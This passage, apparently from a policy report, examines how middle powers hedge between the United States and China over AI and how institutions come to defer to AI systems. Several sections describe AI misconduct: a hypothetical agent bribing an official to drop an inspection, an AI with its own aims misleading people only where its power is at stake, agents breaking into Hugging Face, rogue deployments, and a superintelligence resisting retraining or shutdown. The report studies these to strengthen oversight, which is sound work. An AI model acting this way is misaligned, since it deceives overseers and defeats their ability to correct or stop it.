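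Japan, another founding signatory, has prepared differently. It relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for computing power and frontier models, but it also works with domestic firms such as SoftBank and invests in Japanese-language models for government services. If Washington repeated the June order, Japan would lose the best models but could keep some public services running. Chatham House classes this as hedging, though Japan is guarding against the loss of a supplier while remaining firmly on the American side of the rivalry with China.

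### Hedging in South Korea, Singapore and India

Some countries try to keep useful ties with both superpowers. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) studied three of these "technological swing states". Tran's main argument is that AI is so hard to inspect that rival powers can't verify each other's systems or promises. They therefore need trusted outsiders to audit and certify systems and to translate between different sets of rules, which gives capable middle powers some influence.

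South Korea hedges by delaying a choice between the United States and China. It makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips and sold over half its chip exports to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for its security. When the United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China, South Korea negotiated waivers so that Samsung and SK Hynix could keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies time to move investment elsewhere. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them.

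American promises of chip access proved just as unreliable. In early 2025 South Korea obtained the most favoured status under a new American system for controlling AI chips, but by May the Commerce Department had announced it was scrapping the system. South Korea has since put more effort into its own models, through a national growth fund of 100 trillion won and companies such as LG and Naver.

Singapore cooperates with the United States, China and the EU on different subjects, one task at a time. Tran thinks this is easier for Singapore because its strengths are in data networks, standards and auditing, which a country can adjust far more cheaply than a chip factory. Singapore published a framework for governing AI in 2019, and companies in the region have used it as a template. But it hedges less over hardware than over rules, since many of its large data centres belong to Amazon, Google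 and Microsoft.

India tries to shift the international discussion of AI away from security and towards development, as it did when it chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2023. It works with the United States on chips and military technology while presenting itself as a voice for poorer countries.

All three had joined Pax Silica by early 2026. South Korea and Singapore were founders, and India signed on 20 February, as Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports. Members can still trade with China, so joining doesn't prove that they have stopped hedging, but it does make it harder to tell a hedger from a follower from a list of agreements. A better sign would be whether South Korea kept selling memory chips to China after Washington asked it to stop.

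Tran does not claim that the three governments planned their positions. South Korea may be "hedging" only because it depends on both customers. The study also covers just three cases, and they show influence over standards and summits, which is much less than the power to stop a superpower from doing something dangerous. Hedging seems to be better at protecting a country's own freedom than at checking anyone else.

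### Trading support for access

Forethought, a research organisation, wants middle powers to bargain harder with the United States. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence first, but thinks the race with China is close enough that the United States needs its allies. It proposes that middle powers supply chips, investment and diplomatic support, and in return demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refuses, Forethought thinks they should be willing to turn to China.

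In the optimistic case, access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers rich. AI needs factories, workers, experts and trusted brands to produce anything valuable, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI developers also compete on price, much of the profit should go to the countries that use AI. Forethought proposes strengthening this arrangement by having allies build data centres for AI companies and buy large stakes in those companies.

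The threat to side with China makes this different from ordinary bandwagoning, but it has to be believable. Suppose an ally values American AI at 10, Chinese AI at 8 and American military protection at 5. If Washington withholds its AI, the ally gets 5 by staying and 8 by leaving, so the threat is believable. If Chinese AI is worth only 4, the ally is better off staying, so nobody would believe the threat. The threat therefore works best when the two superpowers are evenly matched, which is also when Cold War donors paid most for countries' support. It would fail if the United States pulled far ahead, which is when middle powers would need it most. South Korea might never be able to use it, because it needs American protection from a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour.

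China also has to want what the allies can offer. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed the United States to approve some advanced chip sales to China case by case. The more chips China can buy from American companies, the less it needs from anyone else. Chip-making machines would be a stronger offer than chips, but China could still break its promises as easily as the United States could.

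Forethought proposes two ways to hold the United States to the deal after it no longer needs its allies. Allies could get kill switches for American data centres and use them if Washington withdrew access, an arrangement close to mutual assured AI malfunction, but between allies. Or the United States could build a superintelligence that refuses to help it overpower other countries.

Both ideas have serious problems. An American president seems very unlikely to let foreigners destroy the country's most valuable machines. A superintelligence that protected other countries would have to keep protecting them even if the American government tried to retrain it, replace it or bomb its data centres. Forethought admits that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, and that many Americans would think it insane. Protection from the United States would depend on nobody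 being able to correct the AI, so the middle powers would also be stuck with any other flaw it had.

### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

A follow-up to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* proposes a binding agreement under which middle powers would try to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to buy AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, the penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to sanctions and then to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

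The agreement would take effect only once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This is a fairly clever way to address the fear of resisting alone. A government could sign early without giving anything up until enough others had joined. The members would then impose penalties together, so a superpower couldn't easily single out one of them.

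The population requirement would be hard to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have well over 20% of world output but only about 9% of the world's people. Adding India would be enough, but India has just joined an American-led initiative, and its government prefers to talk about AI as a means of development.

The coalition would also need rules for checking that nobody was cheating. The proposal borrows these from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). American and Chinese participation is central to MIRI's version, while the middle-power version would try to bring the superpowers in later. MIRI argues that even a partial coalition could be effective if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and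 cloud computing. Middle powers control many of the factories, but Nvidia and the largest cloud companies are American, so a coalition without the United States would lack much of that control.

Forethought's reasoning suggests three objections. The United States may refuse to pause, because a pause is a large sacrifice if its leaders think the risk of losing control is low. A pause would also only delay superintelligence, since somebody will eventually build it. And every member would have a reason to defect. If Washington offered South Korea guaranteed access and unlimited chips to leave, the remaining members would be weaker and the next offer could be smaller. The UAE's deal shows that such offers can be attractive.

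Supporters of the agreement also have good objections to Forethought's plan. Allies that send chips and money to American developers speed up the race. They might gain access to a technology that nobody can control, or provoke the war they hoped to avoid. In the earlier illustration, a perfect guarantee that the patron would keep its word would raise the chance of a good outcome only from 14% to 28%, because the patron could still lose the race, lose control of the technology or end up at war. If success fully protected coalition members and failure left them with nothing, the coalition would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 28%.

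The choice depends heavily on how likely AI developers are to lose control of their systems. A government that thinks this risk is tiny should bargain for access to the winner's AI. If it thinks the risk is large, that access is worth little, and it should try to prevent the race even at poorer odds of success. The coalition seems unlikely to reach a 28% chance of success with the governments now in office, though another incident like the one at Hugging Face could change that.

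Both plans depend on leverage that shrinks as the superpowers build their own supply chains. Their first steps also overlap. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could agree now to consult one another before changing their chip exports under foreign pressure. They could later use the agreement to demand either access or a halt. Waiting until they settle which to demand would waste time when they still have leverage.

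Forethought acknowledges that giving middle powers more influence isn't clearly good for everyone else. It would keep the world from depending entirely on American democracy, and might add pressure for caution. But more strong powers could also mean more wars and more competitors tempted to rush.

### Models that nobody can switch off

A government that can't rely on a foreign company could download an open-weight model instead. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anybody with suitable computers can run it. The June 2026 order couldn't have shut down a copy already running in a ministry's own data centre. Chatham House thinks such models make hedging more practical, since a country can adapt several of them to its own language and laws.

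AI models come from several countries. China has Kimi K3.1 Pro, France has Mistral's models and the United States has Amazon's Ergo. Tran estimates that open models trail closed ones by five to twelve months on benchmarks.

For much government work, such as drafting letters at a tax office, a model that far behind is probably good enough. Suppose a downloadable model passes 65% of a set of tasks, against 85% for the best closed model, but costs much less to run. A user who can check the results could run it twice and still save money. If the two attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. In practice, a model tends to fail at the same tasks each time, so the gain would be smaller.

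A model that lags behind the leader may not be enough to defend a power grid, because an attacker may have the newest one. How much a lag matters also depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubles once a year, the leading model is about 1.4 times as capable as one six months behind. If it doubles every three months, the leading model is four times as capable. Downloadable models would therefore be most useful if progress is slow, when middle powers have less to fear.

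Downloadable models don't remove a country's other dependencies. It still needs chips, and most of the best ones come from an American company under American export rules. The developer can also stop publishing new models. Nobody can take away a copy that a country has already downloaded, but the country has no right to the next version. If China's government decided that its best models were too valuable to share, countries that had relied on Kimi would be left with an ageing version.

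Trusting a model is also difficult. A government that has the weights can test a model as much as it likes, which most customers of a closed model can't do. But as Tran points out, even full access to the weights may not reveal why a model gives a particular answer. A ministry could run Kimi for years without finding a behaviour that somebody had trained it to show only rarely. Using Mistral and Ergo to check some of Kimi's work would help, unless all three shared the same flaw.

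Open weights could be more useful for bargaining than as a permanent replacement for American models. A government that can keep its hospitals and tax offices running without those models can hold out longer when Washington or a developer makes a demand. The same is true of a middle-power coalition, whose members would have to give up outside AI services but could run Mistral's models on chips they already own while the embargo lasted. But they would have to set this up before the dispute began, and the June cutoff came without warning.

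## Deferring to AI systems themselves

A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own computers no longer depends on the company that made the model, but its staff may still get into the habit of accepting whatever the model recommends. This would count as siding with the model, as Hungary sided with Germany, only if an AI system can be an actor in its own right.

### When an AI system counts as a party

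An institution can side with an AI system only if the system has aims of its own, can reward friends and punish opponents, and can keep a promise. A bank's loan-scoring program determines who gets credit, but it serves only the bank's aims and can't offer anyone a deal. Loan officers who stop checking its scores are deferring to the program, but any power they give up goes to the bank.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* sets a similar standard for a conflict between people and AI. The paper considers AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can anticipate what others will do, and that have roughly human-level power, since a much weaker system would pose little danger and a vastly stronger one would have little reason to bargain with people. Goldstein thinks such systems could act together without a government. They might start with something like a strike at companies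 that use AI workers, then pool money for research or their own protection.

Keeping promises is the hardest requirement for an AI to meet. Suppose an AI agent that manages an investment fund offers an official a large reward, r = 0.8, for dropping an inspection. The agent would keep its word with probability 0.9 if left unchanged, but there is only a 30% chance that its developer will leave it running unchanged until the reward is due. The official's chance of getting the reward is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, and the joining payoff is 0.8 × 0.27, or about 0.22, compared with 0.4 in the ten-institution example. So a developer's power to correct its AI also gives others less reason to side with the AI.

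Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, because humans and AI systems would have more to lose from a war if they traded with each other. These rights would also let courts enforce an AI system's promises, which would make siding with it more attractive to institutions.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face met part of the standard, because they pursued an aim nobody had given them and found the means to do harm. But they had nothing to offer anybody, and OpenAI could end the test. Nobody has yet documented an institution siding with an AI system against its controller.

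### What the comparison with states supports

Goldstein borrows a model of war from the political scientist James Fearon. Two sides dispute something worth 1, and fighting would destroy 20% of it. If each has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from a war, so both would do better with an equal split. But if each side believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.56, and no split can give both that much. Wars can also start when both sides agree about the odds but don't trust each other to keep a deal.

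Both problems could be worse with AI. A benchmark score can't be converted into the odds of winning a conflict, and there are no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from. People who think AI will never be more than an obedient tool may put their chance of winning at 100%. An AI system's power could also jump suddenly, so the terms it accepted last year might no longer suit it. If people foresaw this, they would have a reason to attack first.

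The off switch is especially hard to bargain over because it affects every later bargain. An AI system that accepts one is weaker in all future disputes, and people who give it up can no longer enforce the rest of the deal. This part of the argument applies to siding with an AI system as well as to war with one. A government that traded away its power to shut down a system would then depend on the system's goodwill, much as Prussia depended on Napoleon's.

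The comparison is weaker for limiting a conflict. As Goldstein points out, each side will hold back only if it expects the other to, like the two regulators who each hesitated to demand an audit alone. States often solve this problem by not crossing an obvious line, such as a river or the use of nuclear weapons, and it helps that both sides have cities to lose. An AI system may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

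One of Goldstein's remedies is to give AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that there is a border to respect. This seems likely to backfire if the goal is to keep people on the same side, because an AI state with land and money would have a lot to offer human allies.

Unlike states, which can't design their rivals, developers decide how to train an AI system and could build several kinds that cooperate badly with one another. Goldstein also treats humanity as a single side, although the Tlaxcalans' choice suggests that people with old quarrels would take different sides.

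The model also assumes that both sides know they are in a dispute. A check on an AI system can lapse without any dispute, because people want to save effort, trust the system's judgement, depend on it too much to switch it off, or are fond of it.

### Approving without looking

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission before it takes certain actions, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users did this in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the program about 750 times did it in over 40%.

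This wasn't an experiment, and people who keep using a tool probably trusted it more to begin with. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have partly replaced approving each step with watching and stepping in. That may be a better check in programming, where a test often reveals a mistake before it does any damage, but it would be a worse one for making a payment or refusing a benefit claim, where the harm could come before anyone noticed.

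*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work and collected 936 examples of what they used it for. People reported thinking less critically about the AI's work when they were more confident in the AI, and more critically when they were more confident in themselves. The study is only modest evidence because it relies on people's own accounts of how hard they think.

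Managers can cause this kind of lapse by assigning too much work, even if reviewers' attitudes don't change. If one official has to approve 200 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day, each gets less than two and a half minutes. The rules may still require a full review, but the official doesn't have time to do one.

### Trusting the better judge

Experts may also stop checking because they think the AI knows better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

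The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. So a course on AI did not protect these doctors against bad advice. But the trial was small, a good system would make far fewer errors, and there was no group without AI, so we can't tell from it whether doctors do better or worse with AI overall.

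Evidence about government officials is older and more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because the Dutch government had recently resigned over a scandal in which tax officials, partly guided by an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The experiments also used simple numerical predictions, and a chatbot that explains its reasons fluently might be more persuasive.

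### When 98% accuracy isn't enough

Deferring to an AI system can look sensible. Suppose it is right in 98% of yes-or-no cases and a human reviewer is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the AI is right and the reviewer wrong 98 times (0.98 × 0.10), while the reviewer is right and the AI wrong 18 times (0.02 × 0.90). They disagree in 116 cases, and the AI is right in 98 of those, or about 84%. A reviewer who always defers to the AI will make 20 errors instead of 100.

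The same accuracy figures can hide much worse situations.

| In 1,000 cases | Errors are independent | All the AI's errors are in the 20 most serious cases | The reviewer makes all the AI's errors, plus 80 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 116 | 116 | 80 |
| AI right when they disagree | 84% | 84% | 100% |
| AI errors the reviewer would catch | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | None |

Suppose the cases are benefit claims, and in the 20 most serious ones a wrong refusal would leave a family with no income. If the AI gets those 20 wrong and no others, it is still right in 98% of all cases and in 84% of its disagreements with the reviewer. A reviewer who always defers to the AI will get every serious case wrong. A reviewer who defers on ordinary claims but decides the serious ones alone will get 18 of the 20 right and make only two errors in total.

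Even when nobody can tell in advance which cases are serious, the 84% figure is a poor guide if some errors do more harm than others. Always deferring prevents 98 of the reviewer's errors and lets through 18 of the AI's. It is a bad policy if the AI's errors are, on average, more than about 5.4 times as harmful as the reviewer's (98 ÷ 18). If the reviewer's typical mistake delays a payment by a week and the AI's stops it altogether, the AI's errors could easily be that much worse.

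An AI's systematic errors also spread further than human ones, because every office that uses the same model will make the same mistake, whereas individual reviewers make different ones. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses everyone with two part-time jobs, who make up 2% of claimants, and that reviewers who judge for themselves would disagree with it in 90% of those claims and 10% of the rest. A record of disagreements would soon expose the fault, but if the reviewers always defer, there will be no disagreements to record.

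The last column shows what might happen if reviewers learned the job from the AI. They would share its mistakes, so the AI would turn out to be right every time they questioned it. The office would probably conclude that it no longer needed reviewers, when it actually needed reviewers who had learned the job some other way.

An AI system with aims of its own would be even harder to catch. It would have good reason to be accurate in ordinary cases and to mislead people only in the few cases that affected its power, such as whether to restrict its network access. If it misled them in 2% of cases, its record would look just like that of an honest system with a 2% error rate.

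### Advice about whom to side with

If foreign ministries deferred to AI, a country's choice between balancing and bandwagoning could depend partly on which model its diplomats used. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* tested seven models on 100 invented alliance problems, varying the countries involved. All seven recommended balancing most often to each of the study's five main countries. Bandwagoning usually came second or third. For Russia it came second in three models, and for Britain it came third in all seven.

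The study acknowledges that its design accounts for part of this result. Each question paired balancing with one alternative: bandwagoning, buck-passing or seeking to dominate. If the alternatives came up equally often, a model that answered at random would choose balancing half the time and each alternative a sixth of the time.

The models differed more on the use of force. When a question offered only force or restraint, three of them recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. British and Indian diplomats who asked the same model about similar disputes might therefore get different advice without either noticing.

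These models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now badly out of date. The researchers tested the closed ones in December 2024, in English only. The questions were also mostly about states. A model that recommends balancing against China might give quite different advice about restraining an AI company, especially the one that trained it.

Later work suggests that newer models are at least as reluctant to give in. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender or fully accommodate its opponent. This is weak evidence about the advice a ministry would get, because the models were playing leaders in a game rather than advising real ones. But if rival governments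 all relied on models like these, advice that refused to back down might be more dangerous than advice that gave in too easily.

### Too costly to switch off

People who rely on an AI system can lose the skills they would need to manage without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

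The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain the effect. If the effect is real, it came quickly, and switching off the AI would at first leave patients worse off than if the centres had never used it.

Such losses can change an institution's decision even if its view of the danger stays the same. Suppose an office sees a 10% chance that its AI system has a fault that would do 100 units of harm, for an expected harm of 10 units. In the first year, shutting the system down would do 5 units of harm, so the office would switch it off. By the fourth year, the experienced staff have left and shutting it down would do 20 units of harm, so the office would keep it running.

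Two events in 2026 give a rough idea of how much dependence matters. In June, Anthropic switched off models that were only days old and that few people relied on. The Pentagon had used Claude for much longer and got six months to stop, even though officials were calling Anthropic a security risk.

A developer can also come to depend on the model it controls. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). A developer that found a serious fault in such a model would slow its own work by withdrawing it, and might need the model's help to build the replacement.

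### Attachment and the protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

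Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o protest movement. The posts showed both practical dependence and emotional attachment, and Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a collective campaign. Because the posts came from protesters, they can't show how common such feelings were among all ChatGPT users.

The protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. That matters for oversight because the model was known to flatter people, and OpenAI had withdrawn one update in April 2025 for that reason. The flattery was worth correcting, but it was probably also part of why some people loved the model. Still, a company restoring a product for its customers is very different from a public siding with an AI system. A better test would be a regulator ordering a popular model off the market for safety reasons when the model's users could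 vote.

AI companions are common enough to make that test plausible. In a Gallup study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault (2026), *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may be more likely to seek one. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI wasn't replacing human company for most of them.

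A separate survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, also found that over a third of young people had an AI companion. Most of them found it easier to confide in the companion than in some friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Such confidences would be useful to an AI system seeking human allies, and to the company that runs it.

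### How small lapses could add up

None of these lapses would be a disaster in a single office, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many of them together could cause humanity to lose its influence over its own future, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer these systems openly by voting, choosing what to buy and deciding which ideas to spread, and the systems need people to do their work. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want, much as some states funded by oil revenue largely ignore their citizens.

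Each change would make the others harder to resist. Companies that replaced their staff with AI would grow richer and could press for looser rules. Governments that taxed those companies would depend less on voters. AI-written news and entertainment could make all of this seem normal. An institution that held back would lose ground to competitors that didn't, so even people who disliked the trend might keep contributing to it. This could happen without anyone leading a coup, but the argument is similar to the one that AI could free a coup leader from needing followers.

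Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intended. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them if they were losing influence and to help them keep it. He worries more about a small group using AI to seize power.

This is a strong objection to the idea that people would drift into powerlessness without noticing, but a weaker one to the argument about competition. The engineers in the earlier example knew what they were building, and they built it anyway because each expected the others to. Good advice would help them only if it also helped them act together. Greenblatt's condition is also hard to meet, since the reviewers in the benefits office had no easy way to know whether their AI was doing what they intended.

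People also disagree about the pace. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in an October 2026 lecture that people who expected AI to displace humans would have predicted far more unemployment by now, given what today's systems can do (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). This is some evidence that institutions keep people longer than the theory implies. But employment measures only how much institutions need people's work, so it would not show what happened in the Polish study, where all the doctors kept their jobs.

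### What Americans want and what they do

Americans mostly say they want people to stay in charge of AI. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held the first view. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The public's priorities are therefore nearly the reverse of those of politicians who would leave AI companies alone to beat China.

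Voters had no obvious way to act on this in the November election. In the poll, 23% of respondents said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans would, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

People may also act differently from how they answer polls, but Labow found little sign of mass deference in politics. About 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Even these figures probably overstate how many people defer, because a person can ask a chatbot about a candidate and then check the answer.

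Ten per cent of adults is still more than 25 million people, and they rely on a handful of models. Suppose one voter in ten asked AI whom to support, and a bias shared by the models moved one in twenty of those voters from one candidate to the other. Only 0.5% of voters would switch, but the gap between the candidates would change by one percentage point. Friends and relatives also give biased advice, but their biases mostly cancel out.

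### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

The leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about deference in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the 98% example. They think that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

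Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic, which told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

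Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Amodei distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also supported limits on AI that develops its own successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

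He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). All of these companies sell AI that does more and more work without supervision, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before, so each had commercial reasons to sound reassuring.

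Amodei's distinction is sound, and most people accept it when they board a plane that flies largely on autopilot. But it doesn't settle where a task ends and governing begins. Deciding one benefit claim is a task, whereas an AI system that decides every claim, with reviewers who always defer, is in effect setting the country's welfare policy, even though no minister chose to let it govern. Wang's and Altman's statements don't settle this either, since an official could sincerely oppose a "handover of society" while approving 200 of an AI system's decisions a day.

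Ball thinks the industry already expects AI to take over running companies and governments. He calls this a "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think this outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying, "I despise the silent consensus." Ball works for one of Anthropic's main competitors, but he states in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) that the views are his own.

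If Ball is right about the expectation, it resembles Japan's belief in 1940 that Germany was the wave of the future. Such a belief can help make itself true. An agency that expects AI to replace its reviewers within five years has little reason to train new ones now, and without them it will have to defer to AI. Ball admits he could be wrong about the outcome. If companies run entirely by AI began to beat those run by people, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

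## What keeps checks in place

Institutions give up checks for different reasons, and each reason needs its own remedy. An agency that keeps training human reviewers can still notice when its AI system is wrong. But trained reviewers won't protect a regulator that a developer can punish for asking questions, or persuade a ministry to turn down a discount.

### Shared inspectors

Weak institutions often give in because they can't find out for themselves how dangerous a leader is. Suppose ten countries can each afford six specialists, and a thorough test of a frontier model takes 30. No country can run the test alone, but together they can run two at once.

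Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, is the best example so far of an institution checking powerful AI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release. Several other national institutes use its free testing software. It belongs to a ten-member network that includes Japan, Kenya, the EU and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026). Members have run at least three joint testing exercises, the third on AI agents. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier AI risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

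But the institute has no legal power to demand a model. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold them from the institute until American agencies had finished their own tests. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Washington reversed the decision in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The interruption lasted only 17 days, but the models were already public, so the institute had apparently missed its chance to find their faults before release.

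The EU has the opposite problem, with strong legal powers but a small evaluation unit. Organizations with technical expertise could therefore help regulators that have legal authority, as METR already does for the EU's AI Office.

Countries that share one inspector are also all affected when it fails. In August 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of the work around the end of September. Countries that relied on it alone would have had no such tests during the pause, so a group of countries should probably pay for at least two inspectors.

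### A joint response to punishment

A regulator without allies needs some assurance that others will respond if a leading developer punishes it, but those others don't have to be very reliable. Suppose a developer gains 5 units by forcing one country to drop its audits, and loses 2 if that country stops buying its products. The developer still comes out 3 ahead. If nine other countries have promised to stop buying too, and the developer would lose 2 from each, it risks losing another 18. It will then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that they will keep their promise, because a one-in-six chance of losing 18 is an expected loss of 3, which cancels its gain.

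The nearest existing example is an EU trade law. In 2021 China blocked Lithuanian exports after Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in its capital. Lithuania kept the office, but the EU had no quick way to help. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, now lets the EU respond jointly, for example with tariffs or limits on access to public contracts, when a foreign country puts economic pressure on a member state.

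This law would be too slow for most disputes over AI. The European Commission can take about four months just to examine a case, while the American cutoff of June 2026 lasted 18 days. The law applies only to pressure from foreign governments, so it wouldn't cover a company that withheld a model on its own initiative. An AI version would need to cover companies and include a response that members had approved in advance. Members would be more likely to carry out a response that caused them little disruption. Pausing new purchases, for example, would be much easier than switching off a model that their hospitals already use.

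### Access that doesn't depend on silence

Evaluators and customers often gain by keeping quiet, because the developer decides whether they get access again. But evaluators can negotiate much better terms, as METR has. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had no right to share findings from its early work on GPT-4 and Claude outside the companies. By early 2026, it had persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to give it their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information, and the companies had no right to approve its public report.

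That report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made one hard to shut down, but it expected that to change within months. It has since listed a second exercise, which ran from August to October.

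The terms still let companies remove private information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. If a fifth company had left after seeing bad results, readers would have seen the same four names. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. Announcing the participants at the start would make a withdrawal visible, although some companies might then refuse to take part.

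Large customers can ask more of AI developers than evaluators can. The Pentagon used its buying power to remove limits from its AI contracts, and other buyers could use the same kind of leverage to add limits. If a few hundred hospitals and town councils all required suppliers to let outside evaluators publish their findings, a developer would find it costly to refuse them all. The clause would have to be specific, unlike the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without explaining what that means in practice.

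### Duties that start automatically

When a leader is growing fast, a check that needs a new vote may come too late. In the ten-institution example, a leader that doubled its strength every quarter left the others only ten months to act. Legislators can save time by agreeing in advance on a duty that takes effect at a measurable level.

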